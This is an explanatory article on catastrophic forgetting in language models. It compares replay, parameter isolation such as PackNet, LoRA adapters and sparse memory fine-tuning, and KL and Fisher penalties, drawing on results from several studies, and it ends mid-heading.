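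A language model can train on an old example by predicting the text again, with the same loss as in pretraining, or by matching the probabilities the earlier model gave at each token, with the KL divergence as the loss. Suppose the earlier model gave three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the stored text continues with the first. The prediction loss pushes that token's probability towards 1, while the KL loss is zero as long as the new model still gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

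*Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two losses have the same gradient on average if the earlier model wrote the text itself. The first token then appears in 60% of the samples, the second in 30% and the third in 10%, so on average the updates push the model toward the old probabilities. Prediction is noisier, because each sample contains only one of the three tokens. Matching probabilities takes more computation, because the frozen model also has to process every old example.

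### From random inputs to pretraining text

Anthony Robins proposed self-generated replay in 1995 under the name pseudorehearsal. He fed random inputs to a trained network, recorded its outputs, and mixed these input-output pairs into the training on new items. This reduced forgetting of the original items even though the network never trained on them again.

OpenAI replayed real pretraining data when training InstructGPT, the 2022 model that followed instructions better than GPT-3. Reinforcement learning from human preferences had made the model worse on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues reduced these declines by adding the pretraining loss on that data to the reinforcement-learning objective. This worked better than strengthening the KL penalty that already kept the model near its starting point.

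In a 2024 study of continued pretraining, Ibrahim and colleagues raised the learning rate again at the start of each new corpus, lowered it gradually, and replayed some of the old text. Their models performed about as well as models trained from scratch on the old and new data together. Old text made up 5% of the training mix when they moved between two English collections and 25% when they moved from English to German.

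Replaying pretraining text requires having it, which the Gemma 2 team, for example, did not.

### Replacing the original data with samples

Marek and colleagues tested whether a language model's own samples could replace its training data. They first trained a 2-million-parameter model on four tasks in sequence: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding modulo 1,000. With plain training, accuracy on each old task collapsed as the model learned the next. To replay earlier tasks without storing examples, they froze a copy of the current model before each new task and sampled problems and answers of the earlier kinds from it. When they included these samples in the training data, the model forgot nothing.

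By the fourth task, the addition problems came from a model that had kept its addition skill by training on generated problems, so the skill survived being copied more than once. But these tasks are unusually easy to copy because their answers are short and exact and the small model could master them completely.

In their next experiment, which was closer to ordinary practice, Marek and colleagues pretrained a model of 205 million parameters on 30 billion tokens of general educational text, then trained it on 10 million tokens of mathematics over several passes. They used the same low learning rate for every method and a strong replay weight, λ = 10. Plain tuning learned the mathematics well but lost some of its ability to predict the original text. LoRA learned less mathematics and forgot more. Replay with the KL loss forgot least, and self-generated text worked about as well as the real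 pretraining data. Replay with the prediction loss did slightly worse. Each result comes from a single training run.

Getting such samples from a chat model is harder, because it has been trained to reply to a user's message. Marek and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the marker that opens a document in pretraining. It generated text resembling its pretraining data, such as the start of a clinical-trial report, an essay on Cinderella, and Python code. They then trained it on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and measured forgetting with three tests of science and general knowledge.

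The KL loss almost eliminated forgetting, whether the replayed text came from Llama itself or from the public training data of another model, OLMo 3. The prediction loss on OLMo's data caused more forgetting than no replay. Marek and colleagues suggest that this was because Llama had to learn a second new body of text along with the Verilog. The KL loss avoids this because it only trains Llama to match the probabilities it already gave.

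*Self-Preservation in Language Models* (Cho, Chunara and Behrouz, 2026) compared real and self-generated replay on a larger model, Qwen3-4B. The new task was to judge whether a Chinese social-media post supports a given position. The replay data covered four older tasks: exam questions, school mathematics, choosing the likeliest continuation of a passage (HellaSwag), and yes-or-no questions about a text (BoolQ). For self-generated replay, a frozen copy of the model wrote both the questions and the answers from descriptions of these tasks.

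| Accuracy (%) | Before | No replay | Real examples | Self-generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New task | 52.4 | 80.2 | 80.3 | 80.3 |
| HellaSwag, replayed | 73.9 | 67.3 | 74.3 | 73.5 |
| BoolQ, replayed | 85.1 | 79.0 | 84.9 | 85.1 |
| School science, not replayed | 87.7 | 81.6 | 88.1 | 88.0 |
| Pronoun puzzles, not replayed | 60.9 | 55.4 | 61.0 | 61.2 |
| Arithmetic stories, not replayed | 32.0 | 30.3 | 34.5 | 35.1 |

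The model learned the new task equally well in all three cases. Replay also protected tasks it did not include, but less so when it was narrow. When the replay covered only one old task, average accuracy on four tasks outside it fell by 3.99 points, almost as much as the 4.34 points lost with no replay.

### Full models and fast training

Replay can't help much if the network has no room for anything new. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model can store about 2 to 4 bits per parameter, which would limit a model with 6 million parameters to at most 3 megabytes. They trained one model of this size on 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the most compute-efficient amount, and another on 17,000 tokens per parameter, or about 100 billion in total. They then taught both models Spanish, with replay of self-generated text.

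The lightly trained model improved its Spanish without getting worse at English, but the heavily trained model could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. With a strong replay term, the heavily trained model kept its English but didn't learn Spanish. With a weak one, it learned Spanish but lost some of its English. In further tests, larger models forgot less than smaller ones that started with the same pretraining loss, although adding replay made more difference than adding parameters.

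This could matter in practice because developers often train small models for far longer than is efficient, to make them cheaper to run. Marek and colleagues cite up to 60,000 tokens per parameter. But they inferred each model's spare capacity from its size and loss, without measuring how much information it held, and most of their models had no more than 46 million parameters. A model with billions of parameters may have spare capacity that these experiments don't capture.

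In the 6-million-parameter models, a lower learning rate during the new training reduced forgetting but took more steps, and below a certain point, halving the rate simply doubled the number of steps. A higher rate during the original pretraining also reduced forgetting. With replay, Marek and colleagues could train quickly at a high rate and still avoid most of the forgetting.

A learning rate can also be so high that it damages both old and new skills. Cho and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on the Chinese task without replay at five learning rates. At the lowest, 0.0000001, the model gained 12.0 points on the new task and still got 97.0% of its previously correct answers right. At a rate a hundred times higher, it lost 2.1 points on the new task and got only 32.9% of those answers right. These figures average only two runs, but they suggest that researchers should check whether a lower learning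 rate would also prevent forgetting before they credit replay.

### Replay, penalties and facts

*Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (Wang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical account of why replay protects facts better than weight penalties such as EWC. It analyses a simplified one-layer language model that stores a score for each pairing of a token with a possible answer. Training adjusts these scores until the model's predictions match how often each answer follows each token in the training text.

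Replay changes the predictions that training converges to. Suppose John has a mathematics degree in the old text and a law degree in the new text. Training only on the new text leads the model to predict law, whatever it predicted before. If 20% of the training text is old, the frequencies in the data change, and the model converges to a 20% probability for mathematics.

A weight penalty resists changes to the scores but leaves the frequencies in the text unchanged. Wang and colleagues find that the old knowledge about a token survives only if the penalty is strong on every score attached to that token. They argue that this won't happen in a model that stores very many facts, because some of the scores will have had little importance and so will be only weakly penalized. Those scores drift to the same values as they would without the penalty, only more slowly.

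To test this, they invented biographies for 120,000 people, each with a birthday, birthplace, university, degree subject and employer. They trained a model on 100,000 of the biographies first, then on the other 20,000. EWC slowed the forgetting at first, but by the end the model recalled no more about the first group than it did without EWC.

This seems to conflict with the RoBERTa and Gemma 2 experiments, in which EWC preserved general ability. But those runs stopped after a fixed amount of text, so slower forgetting may have been enough. A general skill also depends on weights that matter to many examples, while one person's birthplace may barely affect the Fisher information. The claim that penalties don't move the resting point is also false for some networks, including the two-weight example, where EWC moved it from (2, 2) to (1.02, 2.80). The argument applies to large collections of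 separate facts, and to training that continues until the model settles.

The biographies are also a hard test for self-generated replay, because a model can't use general skills to recover a forgotten birthday. Wang and colleagues compared three ways of prompting the earlier model, Pythia-160M, to write replay text. One used random snippets of the new biographies, and an older method called LAMOL used special start tokens. Their own method, STOC, used the snippets that received the most attention from the model, since these tend to carry specific information. The table shows the share of old facts whose first token the model still predicted correctly when 80% of the training text was new.

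| Prompt for the replay text | All weights trained | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Random snippets | 16.6% | 11.6% |
| Start tokens (LAMOL) | 20.5% | 11.5% |
| High-attention snippets (STOC) | 49.8% | 47.0% |

The model learned the new facts about equally well in all six cases (93% to 94%), but the choice of prompt determined whether it kept a fifth of the old facts or half of them. Wang and colleagues also tried other proportions of new text. LoRA kept fewer old facts than full training in all twelve comparisons, consistent with Marek and colleagues' results for mathematics.

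Even with the best prompts, the model lost about half of the facts, so the near-perfect replay result in the 205-million-parameter experiment does not extend to everything a model knows. That experiment measured average prediction of general text, which a modest sample can represent well. A sample of biographies protects mainly the people who appear in it. When Wang and colleagues replayed real data, replaying one biography of every person preserved more facts than replaying two biographies of half the people, with about the same amount of text.

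### New answers to old questions

On-policy replay keeps the questions from earlier tasks but replaces the old answers with the current model's own. After each task, Chen and colleagues had the model answer questions from all the earlier tasks, scored the answers, and kept the best ones as replay data for the next task. They scored answers either by each task's own measure, such as correctness, or by the model's confidence, meaning the average log-probability it gave to the tokens it had written. Because the model already gives these answers high probability, training on them changes it less than training on answers from another source would.

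The test used the same eight-task sequence as before, and the results below are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The replay budget was 1% of the new task's 5,000 examples, so each round of on-policy replay used only 50 old questions.

| Replay data | Final accuracy | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.02 | −13.93 |
| Stored correct answers | 62.57 | −4.27 |
| Model's answers, chosen by task score | 65.45 | −2.29 |
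| Model's answers, chosen by confidence | 65.11 | −2.08 |

With a 10% budget, the advantage mostly disappeared. Final accuracy was 66.08 with stored answers and 65.92 with the model's own answers, although backward transfer was still better with the model's own (−0.65, against −1.37 with stored answers).

Chen and colleagues then kept the worst-scoring answers instead of the best. Backward transfer fell to −3.47, well below the result with stored answers, which the best-scoring answers had exceeded. Even the worst-scoring answers prevented most of the forgetting that occurred without replay. The researchers interpret their results as evidence that on-policy data is what reduces forgetting, but this experiment mainly shows the value of the filter, because the good and bad answers came from the same model.

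### Choosing what to replay, and when

Old examples take up training time that could go to new ones, so the choice of examples matters. When Cho and colleagues kept the total at 256 examples and gave 59 of them to self-generated replay, the largest performance drop on any task outside the replay shrank from 1.56 points to 0.68. But the gain on the new task, a set of medical exam questions, also shrank, from 1.17 points to 0.49. These figures are rough because they come from only two runs per method.

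When Cho and colleagues replayed all four old tasks, Qwen3-4B kept 96.0% of the answers it had got right on tasks outside the replay, 3.0 points more than with the better pair. They also asked the model to choose two of the four to replay after reading about the new task. At 4 billion parameters, its choices preserved 95.7% of the outside answers, compared with 92.9% for random choices. At 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, the model chose no better than chance.

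Two methods for timing replay draw on the work of Hermann Ebbinghaus, a nineteenth-century psychologist who found that people forget quickly at first and then more slowly. *FOREVER* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures time by how far the weights have moved. One "day" is the distance they move in the first 24 training steps on a task, and replay happens after 1, 2, 4, 7 and 15 days. With the same amount of replay on a sequence of 15 tasks, these widening gaps gave Qwen3-0.6B an average score of 42.5, compared with 40.9 for equal gaps and 37.2 for shrinking ones. The weights move most at the start of each task, so early replay probably counters forgetting as it happens.

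Lu, He and colleagues (2026), in *MSSR*, also widen the gaps between replays, and they choose which examples to replay. They estimate a "memory strength" for each example from its recent loss and the time since the model last saw it, then favour the weakest. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on general instructions, school mathematics and competition mathematics in turn. Its average score across three tests was 54.5 with this method, 52.8 with replay at fixed intervals, and 52.1 without replay. The total gain over no replay was only 2.4 points, most of it from the scheduling and selection.

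### Copying the copy

Self-generated replay preserves the model as it is when it writes the examples. The KL loss is zero when the new model matches that earlier version, so the training target includes the earlier version's mistakes. Suppose a model states some fact correctly in 90% of its samples. Perfect replay keeps it at 90%. If replay is imperfect and a round of training lowers this to 85%, replaying samples from the new model in the next round will train it to stay at 85%, not return to 90%.

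Chen and colleagues found a case in which replaying a model's own answers reinforced its errors. On one set of arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct often gave wrong answers with high confidence, and these passed the confidence filter into the replay data. Its final accuracy on those problems was 59.57%, compared with 61.64% when it replayed nothing and 65.03% when it replayed stored correct answers. The other two models also did worse with their own confident answers than with stored ones, but no worse than with no replay.

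Filtering by the task score avoids this, but it requires an answer key or another outside check. In the experiment with 256 examples, Cho and colleagues checked only that the generated answers had a valid format. In a pilot, they also had Qwen3-1.7B propose extra tasks for its own replay. Its accuracy on arithmetic stories fell from 78.3% to 19.5% after training, partly because it often failed to give a final number that the scoring program could read. The replay did not prevent this loss, but the pilot was one run with no comparison group, so it does not show that the proposed tasks caused it.

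Small losses can also add up. Keeping 96.0% of previously correct answers is a good result for one round, but if every round lost the same share of what remained, only about two-thirds would be left after ten, although some lost answers would probably return. Cho and colleagues tested two updates in a row in only one run, and the results were mixed.

One remedy is to keep the original model and use it to generate the replay data in every round. Its samples would not deteriorate, but they would not cover anything learned later, so each later skill would need its own saved model or stored examples. Replaying real examples of the original behaviour avoids the need for generated copies.

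Rare behaviour is hard to protect even in the first round. If a model shows some behaviour in one of every 10,000 texts it writes, a sample of 1,000 texts has about a 90% chance of containing no example of it. The agent that would question a false invoice may almost never write about one unprompted, so its replay data could preserve its grammar, arithmetic and general knowledge without protecting its response to the invoice.

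## Parameter isolation, from separate columns to sparse memory

Parameter isolation needs no examples of the behaviour it protects, because it leaves all or most of the old weights unchanged.

In the two-weight example, freezing x and training only y on task B would lead to (1, 3), the point that suits both tasks. But this requires knowing that x is the weight to freeze. The first design below avoids this choice by freezing every existing weight.

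### A new column for each task

Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, gave every task its own network, which they called a column. They trained the first column on the first task and froze it. For the second task they added a column with random starting weights, and each of its layers also received the outputs of the first column's layers. In column k, layer i computes

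h(i, k) = f[W(i, k) h(i − 1, k) + Σ U(i, k, j) h(i − 1, j)], summing over the older columns j < k.

Here h is a layer's list of outputs, W holds the column's own weights, U holds the weights on the connections from older columns, and f replaces negative numbers with zero. Training on task k changes only column k's W and U. The connections run only from old columns to new ones, so adding columns doesn't change the first column's output for a given input.

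Since forgetting was impossible, the experiments measured whether old columns helped with new games. A score of 100% meant that a network learned as well, over the whole of training, as a single network that started from scratch. On 12 Atari games, networks with four columns averaged 141%, compared with 133% for ordinary fine-tuning of a network trained on one earlier game. In 3D mazes, networks with two columns averaged 491% and fine-tuning averaged 235%, but the medians were 115% and 112%, so a few mazes account for most of that gap. Old columns could also hinder learning. The worst Atari results came when the new column relied entirely on the frozen visual features and learned none of its own.

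The number of weights grows quickly as columns are added. The tenth column needs ten blocks of weights per layer, one of its own and one for each older column. With equal-sized blocks, ten columns need 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 blocks per layer, compared with one for a single network. Rusu and colleagues compressed the connections to slow this growth, and found that later columns used less and less of their capacity. Someone also had to specify the task so that the network could use the right column.

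### Packing tasks into one network

Mallya and Lazebnik (2017), in *PackNet*, kept the network at a fixed size and reused weights that earlier tasks could do without:

1. Train the network on a task.
2. In each layer, set the smallest 50% or 75% of that task's weights to zero.
3. Retrain the remaining weights briefly to recover the lost accuracy, then freeze them for good.
4. Train the zeroed weights on the next task, with the frozen weights still taking part in the computation, and return to step 2.

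For each task, the method also stores a mask, a record of which weights to switch on.

PackNet started with VGG-16, an image classifier trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, and added three tasks: recognizing bird species, car models and flowers. The comparison included Learning without Forgetting, which trains a network to keep its old responses on the new images. The PackNet results below are averages over all six orders of the new tasks, with half the weights zeroed after ImageNet and 75% after each later task.

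| Error rate (%) | ImageNet | Birds | Cars | Flowers | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New output layer only | 28.42 | 36.76 | 56.42 | 20.50 | 562 MB |
| Learning without Forgetting | 39.23 | 30.42 | 22.97 | 15.21 | 562 MB |
| PackNet | 29.33 | 25.72 | 18.08 | 10.09 | 595 MB |
| Separate network per task | 28.42 | 22.57 | 13.97 | 8.65 | 2,173 MB |

The first pruning raised PackNet's ImageNet error by 0.91 points, to 29.33%. The error did not change while the network was trained on three more tasks.

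Each added task left fewer free weights for the next. The layers involved held about 134 million weights, and the first pruning freed 67 million. The first added task kept a quarter of these, leaving 50.25 million free, and the second left about 37 million. Error on the car task was 16.00% when it was added first, 18.34% when added second, and 19.91% when added third.

If each round permanently takes a quarter of the free weights, only 5.6% (0.75¹⁰) are still free after ten rounds. In this network the tenth task would get about 1.3 million weights, compared with 16.75 million for the first. Taking a tenth each round would leave 35% free after ten rounds, but when Mallya and Lazebnik limited the cars task to a tenth of the free weights, the error rose from 15.75% to 17.84%. Later tasks may need fewer weights of their own because they can also build on the frozen ones. But the network never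 gets a weight back, so its plasticity declines for as long as tasks keep arriving, much as it does under EWC when the importances never fade.

### One adapter per task

LoRA adapters, which train a pair of small matrices beside each frozen one, made it practical to isolate tasks in language models with few added weights. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights, while a rank-8 adapter for it has 2 × 8 × 4,096 = 65,536, or 0.39% as many. Separate adapters for a hundred tasks would add 39%, and switching them all off would restore the original model exactly.

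However, frozen weights guarantee the old behaviour only if nothing new takes part in the computation, and an adapter takes part whenever it is on. Suppose both weights in the two-weight network are frozen at 1, and a new weight z is added to x, so that the network uses x + z wherever it used x. Training on task B takes z to 2. The stored value of x is still 1, but the network now behaves as if x were 3, and the loss on task A is ½ × 10 × (3 − 1)² = 20. Plain training, which changed the old weights freely, raised that loss only to 5.05.

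The same thing happened to a language model in *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The researchers started with LLaMA-7B and an adapter that had taught it to follow instructions. Together these scored 37.5% on the MMLU exam questions, while LLaMA alone scored 34.4%. The researchers then trained on five text-classification tasks in turn. With a single adapter throughout, the MMLU score fell to 23.3%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, although LLaMA's own weights had not changed. Giving each task a new adapter and freezing the older ones helped only a little (28.6%), because all the adapters were active at once.

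Wang and colleagues' method, O-LoRA, also keeps every adapter on, so nobody has to say which task an input belongs to. It tries to prevent interference by making each new adapter orthogonal to the old ones. An adapter adds BAx to a layer's output. A reduces the input x to a few numbers (eight, at rank 8), and B uses those numbers to combine its columns, so the adapter can move the output only along the columns of B. In the notation of a later variant, *Orthogonal Low-rank Adaptation in Lie Groups for Continual Learning* (2025), the requirement is

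B_iᵀB_t = 0 for every earlier task i.

Each entry of this product is the dot product of an old column and a new one, which is zero when the two are perpendicular. If an old adapter moves a two-number output along (1, 0), a new adapter that moves it along (0, 1) meets the requirement. One that moves it along (0.6, 0.8) gives a product of 0.6. Training adds the sum of the squared entries, multiplied by a constant, to the loss. This strongly discourages overlap, but small overlaps can remain.

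The main tests used T5-large, an older language model from Google, on sequences of 5 and 15 tasks.

| Average accuracy after the last task (%) | 5 tasks | 15 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, no protection | 28.5 | 7.4 |
| One adapter, retrained on each task | 43.7 | 1.6 |
| EWC | 50.3 | 45.1 |
| Replay | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| New adapter per task, older ones frozen | 66.4 | 61.2 |
| O-LoRA | 75.8 | 69.6 |
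| Separate model per task | 70.0 | 78.1 |
| One model, all tasks at once | 80.0 | 76.5 |

An adapter trained repeatedly forgets like any other weights. On 15 tasks, it did even worse than retraining the whole model. Its accuracy of 1.6% is far below guessing, so the model was probably answering old questions with the labels of more recent tasks. O-LoRA's lead over EWC is harder to interpret because EWC's results depend heavily on how researchers compute the importances and choose λ.

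O-LoRA trains new adapters to be orthogonal only to old adapters, so it does not directly protect behaviour that comes from the original weights. Later layers also take the adapted layer's whole output as input, so an orthogonal change can still alter what they compute. In the LLaMA experiment, MMLU accuracy fell from 37.5% to 33.6% with O-LoRA, compared with 23.3% without it. The number of orthogonal directions is also limited. An output of 4,096 numbers has room for 512 mutually orthogonal rank-8 adapters, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that sequences of hundreds of tasks need further study.

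They also suggest merging finished adapters into the original matrix to save memory. This doesn't change what the model computes, but switching the adapters off no longer restores the original model, so recovering it requires a saved copy.

### Sparse memory fine-tuning

PackNet and O-LoRA both set aside weights for a whole task. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues at Meta and the University of California, Berkeley instead choose a new set of weights to train at every step. Their method needs no boundaries between tasks.

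Their method requires a model with a memory layer, which holds a large pool of slots. Each slot has a key and a value, both lists of trained numbers. For each token, the layer computes a query, finds the keys that match it best, and outputs a weighted average of their values. Lin and colleagues replaced one of the 22 feedforward layers in a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a pool of 1 million slots. For each token, the layer computed four queries and used the 32 best-matching slots for each.

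Training every slot that a new text uses would still cause forgetting, because some slots do general work such as handling syntax. The method therefore looks for slots that the new text uses often and other text seldom uses. It borrows a formula from document search called TF-IDF, which finds the words that distinguish one document from others:

score(i) = [uses of slot i in this batch / uses of all slots in this batch] × ln[(N + 1) / (n_i + 1)].

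N is the number of batches in a background sample of general web text, here 1,000, and n_i is the number of those batches that use slot i. Suppose one slot accounts for 1% of the slot uses in the new batch and appears in all 1,000 background batches. Its score is 0.01 × ln(1001/1001) = 0. Another slot accounts for only 0.1% of the uses but appears in just nine background batches. Its score is 0.001 × ln(1001/10) = 0.0046, which makes it the better place for new information.

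A training step then works as follows:

1. Run the new batch through the model and count how often it uses each slot.
2. Score the slots and pick the top t, which was 500 for single facts and 10,000 for passages from documents.
3. Compute the loss with all the slots taking part as usual.
4. Update the values of the chosen slots, and leave every other weight in the model unchanged.

In the main experiment, the model learned 1,000 facts from the quiz collection TriviaQA one after another, with each batch made of paraphrases of a single fact. The researchers measured forgetting by the drop in the model's F1 score on NaturalQuestions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google. F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. The score dropped by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning, which learned the new facts at least as well as the other two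 methods.

These are percentages of a low starting score. The ordinary model had an F1 of about 0.14 on NaturalQuestions in runs where the learning rate was too low to teach it anything. Sparse memory fine-tuning also used plain gradient descent, while the other two methods used a form of Adam, because each did best that way. When all three used Adam, the sparse method still forgot less, though by a smaller margin. With plain gradient descent, the best full fine-tuning run reached an F1 of 0.65 on the new facts, but its score on NaturalQuestions fell to 0.01. The sparse method scored above 0.7 on the new facts.

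The memory layer did not prevent forgetting by itself. When Lin and colleagues trained all the weights of the memory model, its loss on school mathematics rose to 3.87, while the sparse method kept it below 1.5. When they scored slots using the new TriviaQA facts as the background sample instead of general web text, the model learned slightly less and forgot much more.

Protection depends on what the sample contains, as it did with the exam questions that supplied the importances for Gemma 2. If a rare behaviour uses a slot in only six of the 1,000 background batches, the logarithm in the score is 4.96, compared with 6.91 for a slot that no batch uses. Training on a new text that uses the slot heavily could easily overwrite it. The background counts also stay fixed during training, so facts learned in one round get no protection in the next unless someone updates the counts. Slots remain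 available indefinitely, which avoids PackNet's shortage of free weights, but any slot can be overwritten.

Lin and colleagues tested only fact learning, and suggested trying larger models and skills such as coding. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) removes one practical obstacle by adding memory layers to existing pretrained language models. It reports that this method learned quiz facts with minimal forgetting, whereas full fine-tuning learned little and severely damaged mathematical reasoning.

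### Google's sleep proposal

Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, combine isolation with self-generated replay. Most of them work at Google Research. Their model has a chain of blocks that update at different rates, for example every 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 steps. The fast blocks take in recent information but soon overwrite it. Before a fast block updates, the model stops taking in new data and goes through a "sleep" phase:

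1. Compute the fast block's update, but don't apply it yet.
2. Add a new low-rank expert, similar to a LoRA adapter, to the next slower block.
3. Freeze everything else and train the expert until the model with the update gives the same outputs as the model without it, using text that the model generates itself.
4. Apply the update, and clear out any experts that the fast block had received in earlier sleep phases.

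In the third step, distillation, the version with fewer active weights teaches the version with more to reproduce its outputs. A router chooses which experts to use for each input. In a second stage, called dreaming, the model writes practice material about what it has recently learned and is rewarded, through reinforcement learning, for material that improves its performance.

In one test, models learned to translate two languages absent from their pretraining, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. A model that relied only on its context window lost most of what it had gained. With three stages of consolidation, the new system did nearly as well as when it learned each language separately. It also beat EWC on three text-classification benchmarks.

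Other results provide little evidence about forgetting. After training on 200 passages, the full system answered 46.2% of questions about them without seeing the text again, compared with 36.2% without dreaming and 32.0% with ordinary fine-tuning. This measures new learning, and most of the gain came from the practice material. When Behrouz and colleagues removed the added experts, scores on three mathematics competitions fell by only 1.0 to 1.2 points. They did not repeat the two-language test without the experts, so it is unclear how much of the protection comes from isolation.

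The slowest block has no slower block to pass its experts to, so they must accumulate there. Behrouz and colleagues suggest building spare weights into the model from the start and switching them on as needed. That keeps the model's total size fixed, but the spare weights could eventually run out, as they do in PackNet.

### Choosing the right weights

Isolated weights are useful only if the system uses them at the right time. In the Atari experiments with progressive networks, the task label determined which weights to use. A language model has to infer this from the prompt, and a wrong choice looks the same as forgetting. If an old adapter is 80% accurate on its task but the router selects it for only 90% of that task's inputs, accuracy falls to 72% when the other adapters get everything wrong, even though the old adapter hasn't changed. A router that keeps training can also forget how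 to route inputs from earlier tasks.

In *Beyond Static Models*, Chen and colleagues note that isolation can also weaken transfer between tasks. In the five-task T5 experiment, separate models averaged 70.0%, ten points below one model trained on all the tasks together. With 15 tasks, however, the separate models did slightly better.

Selection works best for skills that a system needs one at a time. A network playing Pong doesn't need its weights for other games. But a model should refuse harmful requests during every task, including those that use the newest adapter. Storing the old weights unchanged doesn't protect this behavior if the new adapter changes how the model responds.

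## Staying close to the earlier model

The last family of methods limits how far the whole model can move from its earlier version. These methods measure that distance in either the weights or the outputs.

### Penalties and averages

The simplest method penalises every weight change equally, by adding

(λ/2) Σ (θ_i − θ_i,old)²

to the loss on the new task. This is EWC with every importance set to 1, the equal pull that did badly on the shuffled digits. It needs a copy of the old weights and nothing else.

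Weight averaging lets the model train freely and then blends the result with the anchor:

θ = (1 − α)θ_old + αθ_new.

In the two-weight network, plain training moves the weights from (1, 1) to (2, 2). Averaging the two equally gives (1.5, 1.5), with a loss of 1.26 on task A and 0.5 on task B. An equal penalty with λ = 2 stops at the same point. Both methods only set how far the weights move along the line from (1, 1) to (2, 2), and the points that suit both tasks are not on that line. Unlike the penalty, averaging lets a developer test many values of α without training again. But in a large network, a point between two good sets of weights may not be good, and French's weight cliffs could lie in between.

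A KL penalty lets the weights move anywhere as long as the outputs stay similar. It adds

β × average over inputs x of KL(old outputs for x ‖ new outputs for x).

This method uses the KL loss from replay, but the inputs need not be old examples. The developer chooses the inputs and the order of the two models in the KL. Suppose the old model answers a harmful request with probability 0.001 and the new one with probability 0.1. KL(old‖new) is then 0.10, while KL(new‖old) is 0.37. KL(new‖old) penalises this change more because it gives more weight to things the new model does that the old one almost never did. Reinforcement learning on language models usually uses this order.

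### From KL divergence to Fisher information

For small changes, a KL penalty is almost the same as an EWC penalty. Let K(θ) be the KL divergence from the old model to a model with weights θ, on some fixed set of inputs. K is zero at θ_old and can't be negative, so θ_old is a minimum and the slope there is zero. The first term that matters is therefore the second derivative. Only one part of K depends on θ, the average of −log p(y | x, θ) over answers y that the old model would give, and its second derivative at θ_old is

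F_ij = average of [∂ log p(y | x, θ)/∂θ_i] × [∂ log p(y | x, θ)/∂θ_j].

This is the Fisher information matrix. Writing δ_i for the change in weight i,

K(θ) ≈ ½ Σ_i Σ_j F_ij δ_i δ_j.

EWC keeps only the diagonal terms, where i = j. If a task depended on two weights x and y only through x − y, the matrix would have 1 in both diagonal entries and −1 in both off-diagonal entries. Raising both weights by 1 would give a penalty of ½(1 + 1 − 1 − 1) = 0, which is correct because the outputs would not change. EWC would drop the −1s and give a penalty of ½(1 + 1) = 1.

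The approximation gets worse as the change grows. Suppose a model refuses a request with probability 1/(1 + e^−z), where z is a single number, and this probability is 0.9. The Fisher information for z is then 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

| Probability of refusing after training | KL divergence | ½ × 0.09 × (change in z)² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | 0.00052 | 0.00051 |
| 0.80 | 0.037 | 0.030 |
| 0.10 | 1.76 | 0.87 |

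A penalty computed from the outputs themselves stays accurate for large changes and includes the pairs that EWC drops.

### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

Reinforcement learning often forgets less than SFT, and the KL penalty it often includes does not seem to be the whole reason. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) left the penalty out in *RL's Razor*, and their reinforcement-learning models still forgot less than those trained with SFT.

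The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. For supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on mathematics and chemistry, stronger models wrote the answers, and the researchers kept only the correct ones. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO, a common algorithm in which the model writes a group of answers to each question (64 here). Training then raises the probability of answers that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The researchers measured forgetting as the drop in scores on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, following instructions and writing Python.

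A method that learns less will usually forget less, so the researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared reinforcement learning with SFT at the same new-task score. As that score rose, scores on earlier tasks barely changed with reinforcement learning but fell with SFT, most sharply when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with large losses. Repeating the chemistry SFT with models of 7 and 14 billion parameters gave higher scores overall but much the same trade-off. Harmon and colleagues, by contrast, had found that larger models tended to forget less.

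Shenfeld and colleagues wanted to find out what determined the amount of forgetting, which required far more runs than were practical with a language model. They built a small task from MNIST in which a network has to say whether a digit is even or odd, and any digit of the right parity counts as correct. The network first learned this together with a clothing-recognition task, then trained further on digits alone while the researchers measured how much of the clothing task it forgot. They did about 500 runs per method and fitted a curve to forgetting against each possible predictor. The R² in the table is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

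| Change from the earlier network | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(old‖new) on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL(new‖old) on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation between outputs | 0.80 |
| Squared weight changes, scaled by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Internal activations | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Sum of absolute weight changes | 0.34 |

SFT and reinforcement learning runs fell on the same curve when plotted against KL divergence. The fit was looser for the language models, with an R² of 0.71, which Shenfeld and colleagues attribute to noise in the estimates of KL divergence and accuracy.

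The Fisher-weighted result is surprising because the researchers computed the Fisher information on the old task, where it should track the KL divergence for small weight changes. The runs covered learning rates from 0.000003 to 0.001, so many of them probably moved the weights too far for the approximation to hold.

The relation has also appeared with behaviour other than skills. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) fine-tuned models on school mathematics with settings ranging from gentle to aggressive. Safety and helpfulness scores fell as the KL divergence from the starting model grew, though they fell less in larger models.

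### The oracle labels

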